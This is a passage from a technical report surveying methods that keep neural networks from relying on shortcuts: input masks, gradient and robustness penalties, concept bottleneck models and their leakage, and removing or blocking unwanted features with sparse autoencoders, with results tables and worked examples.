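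But $C$ is small only if the attacks reach far enough. With $\kappa = 0.5$, the worst permitted change lowers the curved rule's score for a cow on grass from 4 to 2.25, which still gives "cow" a probability of 90%. Sand is 1.5 units beyond the nearest background the attack can produce. $\kappa$ has to be at least 2 to guarantee the right answer for a cow on sand, because only then can the attack turn grass into sand.

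Random noise has a further weakness, which Heo and colleagues show with a linear model. Suppose $D$ irrelevant features all equal the label $y$ exactly, and one relevant feature equals $y$ plus noise of variance $1/K$. Training adds noise of variance 1 to each irrelevant feature. Averaging the $D$ copies reduces their noise to $1/D$, and the best predictor weights each source by the inverse of its variance. The relevant feature therefore gets a weight of $K/(K+D)$, and the copies share the remaining $D/(K+D)$. With $K = 10$:

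| Irrelevant copies, $D$ | Weight on the relevant feature | Total weight on the copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| 392 (half the pixels of an MNIST digit) | 0.02 | 0.98 |

Restoring the relevant weight to 0.9 in the last row would take noise with a variance of about 350. An exact worst-case attack on a linear model avoids this problem because it shifts all the copies in the same direction, changing the output by $\kappa$ times their total weight, however many there are. In a deep network, though, finding the worst change also becomes harder as the marked region grows.

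Heo and colleagues tested the methods on three datasets: a harder version of Decoy MNIST, in which the label-revealing part fills half the image; the sugar-beet leaves; and ISIC, the skin-lesion photographs with coloured patches in some benign cases. The table gives worst-group accuracy, and training time on ISIC relative to standard training.

| Training | Decoy MNIST (half image) | Leaves | ISIC | Time |
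|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.5% | 54.8% | 55.9% | 1.0 |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2% | 68.2% | 60.2% | 2.3 |
| Random noise in the mask | 19.5% | 64.5% | 55.2% | not given |
| Projected gradient in the mask | 51.4% | 78.5% | 64.4% | 4.9 |
| Interval bounds in the mask | 47.6% | 73.8% | 64.2% | 2.2 |
| Projected gradient and gradient penalty | 95.8% | 76.7% | 67.5% | 7.0 |
| Interval bounds and gradient penalty | 95.0% | 80.1% | 65.2% | 3.5 |

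Combining the methods may have helped so much on Decoy MNIST because each corrected the other's weakness. After training with the gradient penalty alone, the typical gradient in the marked half was only 0.0023, but this was still about a quarter of the gradient in the digit, so the penalty had suppressed both. After training with interval bounds alone, the gradient in the marked half was only a twentieth of the digit's, but its size was 6.7.

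These networks could still depend on the marked feature as a whole. When Heo and colleagues painted over the patches in benign ISIC images, accuracy on those images fell from 99.0% to 62.2% after projected-gradient training and from 98.5% to 81.6% after interval training. The results varied by about 17 points between runs, but the drops suggest that both networks had learned to tolerate changes to a patch but still relied on its presence.

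Schramowski and colleagues' counterexamples put edits of this kind into the training data. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) analysed training on such edits in a simplified linear model. A complete set of valid edits makes the model robust to the shortcuts. When the edits cover only some shortcuts, adding more never lowers worst-group accuracy, but it can lower accuracy on particular groups.

### Penalizing the steepest nearby gradient

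Ghitu and colleagues returned to penalizing gradients, but over a neighbourhood of each training image instead of a single point. Their method, R4 (short for "robustly right for the right reasons"), uses the loss

$$\ell(f(x), y) + \lambda \max_{\|\xi\| \le \epsilon} \big\| m \odot \nabla_x f(x + m \odot \xi) \big\|.$$

The method changes the marked pixels to find the point where the output is most sensitive to them, and penalizes the sensitivity there. The curved rule now incurs a penalty, because its slope is zero at $x_2 = 1$ but reaches 7.5 in size within a distance of 0.5.

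If the marked gradient is at most $\delta^*$ throughout the neighbourhood, changing the marked pixels within it can move the output by at most $\delta^*\epsilon$, because the total change cannot exceed the steepest slope times the distance. Ghitu and colleagues state a looser bound, $\delta^*\epsilon(1 + \epsilon/2)$. Their proof assumes that small gradients imply small curvature, which is not true in general. The argument above does not need that assumption.

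Finding the true maximum is intractable, so they approximate it in three ways:

- Rand-R4 tries random changes to the marked pixels and keeps the worst one.
- Adv-R4 searches for the worst change with projected gradient descent.
- Cert-R4 passes intervals through the network and back again to calculate a guaranteed upper limit. It builds on a technique from Wicker, Heo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks*.

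The formulas given for these approximations measure how much the gradient changes from its value at the training image. That measure alone would not penalize the rule $z = 4x_2$, because its slope is 4 everywhere, so the penalty must also include the size of the gradient at the training image.

The next table compares R4 with earlier methods. Decoy MNIST here has the original small corner squares, so its scores are not comparable with those above. Salient ImageNet marks relevant and irrelevant regions in ImageNet photographs. Its last column, relative core sensitivity, compares the network's accuracy when only the relevant region is free of noise with its accuracy when only the irrelevant region is. A score of 0 means the two accuracies are equal, and 100 is the best possible score.

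| Training | Decoy MNIST, worst group | ISIC, average | ISIC, worst group | Leaves, worst group | Salient ImageNet, accuracy | Salient ImageNet, core sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 22.4% | 82.0% | 51.7% | 52.5% | 99.1% | 48.5 |
| Gradient penalty (2017) | 85.4% | 72.5% | 63.0% | 64.8% | 95.5% | 51.6 |
| Interval bounds and gradient penalty | 88.1% | 83.3% | 70.9% | 76.0% | not tested | not tested |
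| Rand-R4 | 88.9% | 87.3% | 78.2% | 66.5% | 98.2% | 62.4 |
| Adv-R4 | 89.5% | 85.7% | 66.7% | 79.2% | 99.1% | 68.5 |
| Cert-R4 | 94.7% | 85.4% | 71.5% | 82.3% | not tested | not tested |

No version of R4 is best in every test, and some scores vary widely between runs. For example, Rand-R4's worst-group accuracy on the leaves had a standard deviation of 29 points.

The method also works on text. Ghitu and colleagues added the word "spielberg" to every positive film review in a training set and "jonah" to every negative one, then assigned the two words at random in the test set. BERT, a language model, scored 0.1% on its worst group after standard training, 64.7% with the 2017 penalty and 83.0% with Adv-R4.

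### What the restriction costs in accuracy

On ISIC, the 2017 penalty reduced average accuracy by 9.5 points, while Rand-R4 raised it by 5.3. Both methods used the same masks, so ignoring the patch did not cause the loss. Ghitu and colleagues calculated how much the network's gradients could change when the pixels changed slightly. The penalty cut this range from 0.42 to 0.0017 in the marked regions and from 0.45 to 0.002 elsewhere. They concluded that the network had become insensitive to everything and had learned little even from the lesion. However, the size of the loss depends on the implementation. In Heo and colleagues' experiments, the same penalty lowered average accuracy on ISIC by only 0.9 points.

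Whether a better restriction improves accuracy depends on the test. The ISIC average gives equal weight to cancers, benign lesions with a patch and benign lesions without one, and the patch is misleading only for the last group. In Heo and colleagues' results, combining projected gradients with the gradient penalty raised this average from 77.3% to 79.6%, but the average for just cancers and benign lesions with a patch fell from 88% to 85%. Accuracy on cancers alone fell from 79.6% to 70.4%, and with the gradient penalty alone it fell to 63.2%. A clinic would have to weigh the additional missed cancers against fewer false alarms.

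Salient ImageNet has no group on which relying on the shortcut lowers accuracy. On this dataset, Adv-R4 matched the accuracy of standard training while relying more on the relevant regions. This is weak evidence that the restriction doesn't reduce accuracy, because the experiment used only six classes and the reported accuracies are all consistent with a test set of 112 photographs. If the test set was that size, the 2017 penalty's 3.6-point drop in accuracy amounts to four photographs.

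Masks also help limit the loss of accuracy from certified training. When Wicker and colleagues constrained the gradients of the whole image, accuracy on handwritten digits fell by about two points for every 0.01 added to the permitted change in each pixel. It fell by 5% on images of skin conditions and by 3% on chest X-rays.

### Limits of scale

Interval bounds become too loose to be useful in large networks. Heo and colleagues recommend them only for networks with fewer than four layers, and Ghitu and colleagues report no Cert-R4 results for either of their larger models, BERT and ResNet-18. Cert-R4's worst-group accuracy also dropped quickly when they added or removed layers without retuning the method. Rand-R4 and Adv-R4 run on the larger models, but they can miss the steepest gradient in a neighbourhood, so a low penalty does not prove that the network ignores the marked region even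 within that neighbourhood.

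## What annotations of inputs rule out and what they miss

Even a penalty that worked perfectly would only make a network ignore what somebody had marked. On images, people usually draw outlines or rectangular boxes. In text, they mark the words that justify a label, or words that should not count. They can mark each example or write one rule for a whole dataset, such as a list of names that a film-review classifier must ignore. Heo and colleagues note that a mask usually targets a shortcut people already know about, and that making masks by hand can be impractical. A program can make them if the shortcut is easy to recognize or appears systematically, as the coloured patches in the skin-lesion photographs do.

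### Judging a network's features instead of drawing masks

ImageNet has about 1,300 training photographs for each of its 1,000 classes, too many to outline by hand. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, asked people to judge a network's features instead. They used an adversarially trained ResNet-50, because people can recognize the features of such networks more easily. The ResNet-50's last internal layer has 2,048 units. For each class, they multiplied each unit's average activation by its weight for that class and kept the five units with the largest products.

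Five workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, judged whether each unit responded to the main object, a separate object or the background. They saw the five photographs that activated the unit most, heat maps of the regions responsible, and copies altered to activate the unit more strongly. The unit counted as a core feature for that class if at least three workers chose the main object, and as a shortcut if at least three chose either of the other answers.

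The study covered five units for each of 232 classes, which gave 1,160 class-unit pairs. Workers judged 160 of these pairs, spread over 93 classes, to be shortcuts. They judged all five units to be shortcuts for "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt".

For each unit, Singla and Feizi then took the class's 65 most strongly activating photographs and used the unit's heat maps as masks, so a verdict on five photographs supplied masks for 65. To check the shortcut masks, they showed workers the heat maps for the five photographs of the 65 that activated the unit most and the five that activated it least. For 152 of the 160 shortcuts (95%), most workers said both sets of heat maps highlighted the same thing. The dataset has 52,521 images and required 6,600 judgements, about one for every eight images.

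*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) extended the work to all 1,000 classes and found 4,370 core pairs and 630 shortcuts. A similar check confirmed 96.5% of the core pairs but only 86.8% of the shortcuts. The masks a designer needs to ban shortcuts therefore failed the check almost four times as often as the core masks.

The masks also show what existing networks rely on. A standard ResNet-50 recognized 95.4% of drakes (male ducks). Adding noise to any of the shortcut regions, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 points, while noise on parts of the bird lowered it by at most 4.6. Singla and Feizi found that, across all the classes studied, four standard networks lost about as much accuracy from noise in shortcut regions as from noise in core regions.

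This procedure finds only shortcuts that appear among five units of one network. Shortcuts were more common among the fourth- and fifth-ranked units than among the top three, so a longer search would probably find more. Workers would be unlikely to see a fragile cue, such as the coat texture in the cow-and-camel example, because adversarial training discourages networks from using it. Singla and Feizi add that the method may miss cues that heat maps cannot display, such as a person's gender or race.

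### Banned cues and allowed cues

Marking irrelevant features rules out only those features, so the learner can still use any others. Marking relevant features can restrict the learner to those features, if training excludes everything else. For example, suppose every cow photograph in the earlier example also has a small tag in the corner that nobody has noticed. There are now four binary features: the animal, the background, the coat texture and the tag.

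| What the learner may use | Rules that fit the training data |
|---|---|
| Everything | 16,384 |
| Everything except the background | 64 |
| Only what lies inside the animal's outline | 4 |
| Only the animal itself | 1 |

Banning the background still allows every rule that uses the tag. Allowing only the area inside the outline removes those rules, even though nobody knew about the tag. Four rules remain instead of one because that area also contains the coat texture.

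With an allowed list, the annotator may leave out legitimate evidence. For example, doctors judge whether a heart is enlarged partly by comparing its width with the width of the chest, which a mask drawn tightly around the heart would exclude.

Researchers disagree about whether it is easier to mark the right reasons for a label or the wrong ones. Friedrich and colleagues think that people can more easily identify a wrong reason than the right one. Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, think that marking the right reason is much easier than listing every mistake a model might make. The first claim fits cases where the only problem is a known shortcut, such as a grey square, which an annotator can mark without understanding the task. The second fits cases where the shortcuts are unknown, so nobody can list them, but an expert may still be able to point to the evidence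 for a label.

Marking the right evidence does not stop a model from using other evidence unless the training method enforces that restriction. In Friedrich and colleagues' comparison on clothing pictures with a label-revealing square, the model scored 58.3% with no correction, 58.2% with the reward-based method HINT, and 89.4% with a gradient penalty on the square.

### Training on the right reasons

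Tao and Shokri object to penalizing wrong reasons because a model that avoids one wrong reason has not necessarily learned the right one, and because designers who already know about a shortcut could remove it from the data instead. They also argue that adding an explanation penalty to the ordinary loss can stall training, since the two terms may push the weights in opposite directions.

Their method adds a "mapping" layer between the part of the network that extracts features and the part that classifies them, then alternates between two training steps. In one step, the whole network learns from the labels as usual. In the other, the network processes the full image and a copy showing only the marked region, and training adjusts only the mapping layer to make the full image's features resemble the copy's. The mapping layer therefore learns to filter out features from the unmarked area.

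They tested it on small networks with two classes. One task used simple drawings of foxes with triangular heads and cats with round ones, and the masks marked the top of the head. Another used photographs of two bird species that differ mainly in beak size. In some training sets, they added a square that revealed the label, but they left the square out of the test images.

| Training set | Labels only | Gradient penalty | Tao and Shokri |
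|---|---|---|---|
| 50 drawings | 59.4% | 61.0% | 75.0% |
| 1,000 drawings | 83.7% | 81.5% | 90.3% |
| 50 drawings with the square | 62.0% | 57.3% | 72.9% |
| 1,000 drawings with the square | 60.1% | 60.5% | 72.8% |
| 60 birds | 68.4% | 74.9% | 86.0% |
| 60 birds with the square | 69.8% | 73.3% | 87.8% |

The masks also reduced ambiguity directly. Networks trained on the same 50 drawings agreed on 56% of test images when they learned from labels only, and on 93% when they learned with the new method.

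But the method did not exclude the square. With the square present, training on 1,000 drawings gave no better accuracy than training on 50, and accuracy was 17.5 points lower than with 1,000 clean drawings. Tao and Shokri acknowledge that they cannot force a model to use only the right reasons, so in practice their allowed list is only a strong preference.

Their cost estimate is less favourable than they suggest. They put the price of a label at 1.2 cents and a box at 3.6 cents, so an image with both costs four times as much as one with only a label. Reaching about 75% accuracy on the drawings took 50 images with boxes ($2.40) or 500 with labels alone ($6.00). Reaching about 88% took 500 images with boxes ($24) or 1,500 with labels alone ($18). The boxes are still worthwhile if images are scarce, as with rare diseases.

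### Treating the marks as incomplete

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Not to Learn*, treat human annotations as weak guidance that may omit legitimate evidence. They object to methods that suppress everything outside the annotated region equally. Their own method penalizes outside regions only when the network's prediction depends on them.

Their method divides each photograph into 50 regions and searches for a small set that supports the prediction by itself and weakens it when removed. If the most important region lies outside the mask, training reduces its influence. For less important regions outside the mask, training penalizes only the support that each one adds. These penalties apply at every tenth training step, and only to photographs that the network already classifies correctly with more than 75% confidence.

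This penalty leaves minor context alone, but it can still apply to valid evidence that the annotator forgot to mark. It is largest on that evidence if the network relies on it most.

The researchers tested three networks on two datasets with object masks. Average accuracy across the six combinations was 64.2% with ordinary fine-tuning and 68.6% with their method. A control that used the same masks only to blank out the backgrounds of some training images averaged 67.6%, so more than three quarters of the improvement came from having masks at all. Their method beat both this control and a second one, which swapped in backgrounds from other photographs, in only three of the six combinations. Their method also made training 1.8 to 10.9 times slower.

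The same idea was also tried on a model that operates Android phones, with a box around the button it should press. The share of correct clicks rose from 84.6% to 89.2%. All the reported rates are consistent with a test set of 65 tasks. If that was its size, the gain is three more correct clicks, from a single training run.

### When the problem is not a region

Masks work best when the shortcut and the evidence occupy different parts of the image. The chest drain described at the start of this report often lies across the lung that a doctor needs to examine, so an outline of the lung includes the drain, and a mask over the drain also hides some of the lung.

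Other shortcuts are not confined to one part of the image. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) combined chest X-rays from two sources. In the training set, 90% of the patients with enlarged hearts came from one source, and in the test set 90% came from the other. The sources differed well beyond the lungs, so the researchers masked the edges of each image. In a second task, the shortcut for pneumonia was the direction of the X-ray beam through the patient, front to back or back to front, which changes how the whole chest looks. The masks for this task were boxes around the signs of disease.

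The table gives AUC, where 0.5 is chance. "Matched features" means training penalized differences between the network's internal responses to the original image and to a copy with the pixels outside the mask scrambled. GradMask is a variant of the gradient penalty.

| Training | Heart, shortcut | Heart, no shortcut | Pneumonia, shortcut | Pneumonia, no shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.20 | 0.76 |
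| Scrambled outside the mask | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Matched features | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Gradient penalty (2017) | 0.57 | 0.93 | 0.21 | 0.75 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.75 |

On the heart task, the best method recovered less than a third of the accuracy lost to the shortcut. Scrambling the edges removed their shapes, but the network trained on those images still scored 0.13 lower when the source predicted the disease. It must have identified the source from the permitted area or from the overall brightness of the scrambled pixels, which scrambling preserves. The masks could also do harm when there was no shortcut. Matching features lowered the heart score from 0.93 to 0.63, although that result varied widely between runs.

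A network can also rely on the right part of an image but use it wrongly. On the pneumonia task, GradMask increased the overlap between the network's important regions and the annotated boxes from 0.10 to 0.17, but the network's diagnoses were no better than chance. Matching features gave the best diagnoses and slightly reduced the overlap. Viviano and colleagues concluded that heat maps are a poor guide to whether a model will generalize, though they tested only small medical datasets with large shifts. Chen and colleagues report a similar mismatch for a version of Schramowski and colleagues' penalty. On one network, it raised the share of images whose most important region lay on the object from 87% to 91%, while accuracy fell from 79% to 70%.

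A mask shows where the evidence is but not which property of it matters. In the bird photographs, a box around the beak contains its colour as well as its size. To check which rule a network has learned, a designer can build new images that obey the intended rule but look different. Tao and Shokri did this for networks trained to tell whether a triangle points up or down, by testing them on a vertical slice cut from the middle of each triangle. After training on 50 triangles, the networks scored 83.9% on whole triangles and 83.3% on slices, so they had probably learned something close to the intended rule. Building such a test for pneumonia would be much harder.

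### Missing and faulty masks

Designers may not need a mask for every example. Ghitu and colleagues report that R4, their penalty on the steepest gradient near each image, can work with masks on only 20% of the training set. They lowered weight decay along with the number of masks so that general smoothing could not compensate for missing masks. On Decoy MNIST, the certified version of R4 kept almost all its worst-group accuracy until no masks were left, while the original gradient penalty's accuracy fell quickly as masks were removed. This dataset is an easy case because every image has the same kind of square in a corner, so a few masks are informative about all of them. Where each class has its own shortcut, as in ImageNet, the annotated 20% would have to include examples of each shortcut.

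They also damaged the masks in four ways, on Decoy MNIST and on skin images with added coloured squares. Enlarging the masks did the most harm because it made the network ignore part of the object. Shifting them slightly or moving them elsewhere also reduced accuracy, particularly when the masks were large. Shrinking them had little effect. They advise designers to prioritise the quality of masks over their number. When annotators mark irrelevant regions, it is safer to leave doubtful borders unmarked. Annotators who mark relevant regions are safer drawing the outline generously, because a tight outline excludes the same pixels as an enlarged mask over the irrelevant region.

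Even accurate masks can backfire if they miss some of the shortcuts, because the model may rely more on those instead. Ghitu and colleagues acknowledge this problem but attribute it mainly to the earlier stage of finding shortcuts and making masks. Better training methods therefore won't solve the problem, and people who mark only irrelevant features have to find all the important shortcuts themselves.

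## Restricting a model's internal concepts

Masks mark regions of an input, but people often object to certain properties wherever they appear. Someone identifying birds, for example, may accept wing shape as evidence but reject the presence of water. Concept methods therefore apply the restriction to variables inside the network that represent properties. Designers can name the properties in advance and train the network to use them, or they can train a network normally, inspect the variables it has developed and remove the ones they reject.

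### Predicting named concepts first

A concept bottleneck model predicts named concepts from the input, then predicts the label from those concepts alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, turned ordinary image classifiers into such models in four steps:

1. Annotators give each training image $x$ a list of $k$ concept labels $c$, such as "black wings", as well as its final label $y$.
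2. The designers resize one layer of the network so that it has one unit per concept.
3. They train the part up to that layer, $g$, to predict the concepts from the image.
4. They train the rest, $f$, to predict the label from the concept layer.

The prediction is $f(g(x))$, so the image can influence it only through $k$ numbers. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two parts. In independent training, $f$ learns from the annotators' concept labels. In sequential training, it learns from the predictions of a finished $g$. Joint training fits both parts at once by minimizing

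$$L_Y\big(f(g(x)), y\big) + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{k} L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x), c_j\big),$$

where $L_Y$ is the error on the label, $L_{C_j}$ is the error on concept $j$, and $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts matter.

One task was to grade arthritis in knee X-rays on a scale from 0 to 3, using ten concepts such as bone spurs. Another was to identify 200 bird species from 112 attributes. In a variant of the bird task, the researchers pasted each species onto its own kind of background, then reassigned the backgrounds in the test set.

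| Training | X-ray error (root mean square) | Bird error | Bird error, backgrounds reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.441 | 17.5% | 62.7% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 48.2% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 49.6% |
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 48.2% |

The bottleneck did not reduce performance on the X-rays, which doctors grade partly using these same concepts. A sequential model trained on a quarter of the X-rays matched the standard model trained on all of them. On the birds, the bottleneck lowered accuracy by 2 to 7 points.

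A user can also change the answer by correcting a concept at test time. Supplying the true values of two concepts cut the X-ray error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. This figure is optimistic because the corrections came from the dataset's annotations, which a real user might not agree with. Corrections helped the independent model most. In a joint model with too small a $\lambda$, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased the error.

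### The concept detectors have a version space too

Concept labels move some of the ambiguity from the class label to the concepts. In the cow-and-camel example, suppose annotators add the concept "hump". Every camel in the training set has a hump and stands on sand, so a detector that responds to sand fits the concept labels perfectly. All 64 rules that fitted the original labels also fit the hump labels if their answers are reversed. Adding horses on sand, labelled "no hump", would rule out the sand detector.

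Koh and colleagues explain their background result in the same way. Many species share each attribute, so each attribute appears against many backgrounds and the background predicts it poorly. The bottleneck models still misidentified nearly half the birds when the backgrounds changed, which suggests that their concept detectors still used backgrounds.

High accuracy on a bird concept also does not establish that the unit detects the property it is named after. Individual annotations were noisy, so the researchers gave every bird of a species the attributes that most of its members had. A unit that recognized crows by their beaks would therefore score perfectly on "black wings" for crows.

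### Leakage through concept scores

Even a detector that is always right can carry extra information, a problem called leakage. Suppose the task is to separate water birds from land birds, every bird in the dataset has black wings, and "black wings" is the only concept. The true concept is useless for the task, so a classifier that relies on it can do no better than 50%. But a jointly trained network could give a score of 0.74 when there is water in the background and 0.71 when there isn't. Both scores mean "black wings", so concept accuracy is 100%. If every water bird has water behind it, the final layer can compute

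$$z = 400\,(\hat{c} - 0.725),$$

where $\hat{c}$ is the concept score. This gives $z = 6$ for 0.74 and $z = -6$ for 0.71, and the correct label gets a probability of 99.8% either way.

Rounding the score to 1 brings accuracy back to 50%. The same happens if a user sets the score to exactly 1 to confirm that the wings are black, because $z$ becomes 110 and the model calls every bird a water bird.

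The concept loss would push both scores towards 1, but a difference between them can remain. Many models pass the final layer the raw values from which they calculate the probabilities. Raw values of 5 and 6 correspond to probabilities of 0.993 and 0.998, which both give a concept loss close to zero, but the gap between 5 and 6 is large enough for the final layer to use easily.

### Measuring leakage

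In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues showed that leakage does not require joint training. They trained a network to score whether a handwritten digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5, using images that contained neither. A second network then used the two scores to predict whether the digit was odd or even. Neither concept was ever present, so accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69%. Each score reflects how close an image is to the detector's decision boundary, and this distance happens to carry information about other digits.

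Missing concepts make leakage worse. In another test, the label depended on whether at least two of three numbers were positive, and the model had concept labels for only two of them. A classifier given the true values of those two concepts reached an AUC of 0.875, while a jointly trained bottleneck reached 0.999. Adding a spare unit for the missing concept did not prevent leakage through the other units.

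Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure the excess information about the label in each concept score:

$$\mathrm{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat{c}_i, y) - I(c_i, y)}{H(y)}\right).$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the amount of information one variable provides about another, and $H(y)$ is the uncertainty in the label. In the black-wings example, with equal numbers of water and land birds, the score contains one bit of information about the label, the true concept contains none, and $H(y)$ is one bit, so CTL is 1, its maximum. A companion measure quantifies information about other concepts in the same way.

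Ordinary accuracy doesn't always reveal the problem. Parisini and colleagues compared two models of simple 3D shapes, both with perfect concept and label accuracy. When given the true concepts, one model did as well as a classifier trained on those concepts, and the other fell 67 points short. Across eight test settings, the correlation between CTL and this shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

### Attempts to stop leakage

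The simplest remedy for leakage is to round each concept score to 0 or 1. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), rounding brought accuracy back down to about chance on tasks where the concepts were uninformative. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) also reports weaker leakage with binary concepts. But rounding does not fully prevent leakage, because Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together reveal a lot about an image.

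In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) instead penalize any variation in a concept's unit that the concept label does not explain. For a yes-or-no concept, the penalty is the squared distance between the unit's value and a fixed target, 3 for "yes" and −3 for "no". To test the method, they withheld some known properties from the concept list and measured how much of the uncertainty about those properties the concept layer removed.

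| Dataset | Leakage, ordinary bottleneck | Leakage, strongest penalty | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (simple objects) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Birds | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| Animals | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

In the first two datasets, the listed concepts contain little information about the label, so most of the ordinary model's accuracy had come from leakage. Almudévar and colleagues reasonably argue that the lost accuracy is not a defect, since it reflects the model using less unlisted information. On CIFAR-10, however, the penalty lowered accuracy by more than three points and removed hardly any leakage.

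*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports less leakage and higher accuracy across six kinds of bottleneck model. Its penalty reduces the information the concept layer retains about the image but preserves the information it retains about the label. The penalty may therefore leave in place a shortcut that a designer wants to exclude, because a shortcut is information about the label. The paper also measures leakage with scores that Parisini and colleagues criticize. One of these scores, the Oracle Impurity Score, tests only whether a concept's unit reveals other concepts.

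Other recent work changes the model's architecture or the test for leakage. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) arranges concepts along a tree of decisions, so each prediction depends only on the concepts along one path. With $m$ decision points, a model needs about $m$ times as many random, meaningless concepts to leak the same information. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) shuffles the concept labels among the training images and retrains, so any useful accuracy that remains must come from leakage. In this test, the paper's own model showed no sign of leakage, but "label-free" bottlenecks, which get their concepts from other AI models instead of annotators, leaked strongly.

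*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that designers should accept some leakage, because real concept lists are nearly always incomplete. With only 22 bird concepts, a model without leakage identified 47.6% of birds correctly, while a model with 500 additional unlabelled units identified 73.3%. The larger model also responded well to corrections, because training penalised it for wrong answers after all 22 concepts had been set to their true values.

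This is a good argument for leakage if the aim is an accurate model that users can correct, but a poor one if the aim is to exclude features. Espinosa Zarlenga's definition of benign leakage requires the extra units to keep all the information in the image that predicts the label and is missing from the concepts. On Waterbirds, that would include the background. The paper treats shortcut learning as a legitimate concern but sets it aside as a problem for neural networks generally.

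### Removing features judged irrelevant

Nobody has a complete list of concepts for a language model, so researchers look for the ones it has already formed. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used sparse autoencoders to write each internal activation $x$ as

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i + b + \epsilon(x),$$

where each $v_i$ is a direction that ideally has one meaning, $f_i(x)$ is how active it is, $b$ is a constant and $\epsilon(x)$ is whatever the autoencoder fails to explain. Only a few of the $f_i(x)$ are above zero at once.

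To test SHIFT, a method for removing features that people judge irrelevant to a task, researchers trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. The classifier used the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model. All the professors in the training set were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the labels as well as profession did. The researchers estimated how much setting each feature to zero would change the classifier's error, and identified 67 influential features. They read the passages that activated each one most, judged 55 to be irrelevant to profession, and set those to zero.

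The test set had equal numbers of men and women in each profession. In the table, gender accuracy shows how well the classifier's answers match gender instead of profession, so 50% is ideal.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck on the same model | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| 55 individual neurons removed | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
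| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

SHIFT used no labelled examples of male nurses or female professors, and nobody had to suspect beforehand that the classifier relied on gender. Removing the gender features somewhat damaged the intended rule, since retraining on the original ambiguous data raised accuracy by 4.6 points. The retrained classifier matched one trained on balanced data. The method's main drawbacks are that it needs human judgements and the computing power to train the autoencoders.

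Later versions choose features without a human judge. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, uses a classifier trained to detect the unwanted signal. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) chooses the features that most affect gender accuracy on balanced data. With autoencoders specialized for the subject, it raised worst-group accuracy to 88.5% without retraining. Both methods need labels for the shortcut, so unlike the earlier version, they work only when it is known in advance.

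### Blocking directions during fine-tuning

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, intervenes while the model is learning. Someone first identifies directions that represent an unwanted concept. If the columns of $V$ are those directions, at right angles and of length one, training replaces each activation $h$ with

$$h' = h - VV^{\top}h.$$

This removes the part of $h$ that lies along the blocked directions. The weights that take $h'$ as input receive no signal from those directions, so increasing the model's reliance on the concept there would not reduce the fine-tuning loss. In the two-feature example, blocking the background would leave its weight at zero while the animal's weight grew to 4.

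In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) compared the method with their own. They used nine training sets, each of which taught a language model a wanted trait and an unwanted one together. One set contained dangerous advice about extreme sports, translated into French. The wanted trait was answering in French, and the unwanted trait was harmful behaviour on unrelated subjects. They scored both traits because a method can suppress the unwanted one simply by preventing the model from learning.

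On average, concept ablation gave a worse trade-off between the two traits than the best methods, including two older ones. One of the older methods, preventative steering, pushes activations towards the unwanted trait during training, so that the model has less need to learn it. The ranking is tentative because results varied widely across the nine tasks.

### Redundant encoding

Blocking a direction does not remove a concept that the network also stores elsewhere. Suppose ten internal directions carry the background in the two-feature example, each as strongly as one direction carries the animal. If training starts from zero, the animal and every unblocked copy get equal weights. With weights that add up to 4, as before:

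| Background copies blocked | Total weight on the background | Probability of "cow" for a cow on sand |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.6 | 4% |
| 5 | 3.3 | 6% |
| 9 | 2.0 | 50% |
| 10 | 0 | 98% |

Blocking half the copies of a concept has almost no effect, and missing one copy is enough to leave the model's behavior ambiguous. In a deep network, earlier layers could also learn to encode the concept in a new direction while the old one is blocked.

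SHIFT offers some evidence that redundancy is not always so severe. Marks and colleagues retrained their classifier on data in which gender still predicted every label, yet its answers matched gender only 52% of the time. The model must have retained few usable traces of gender. But the model was small, the classifier was simple, and gender was easy for the researchers to recognize.

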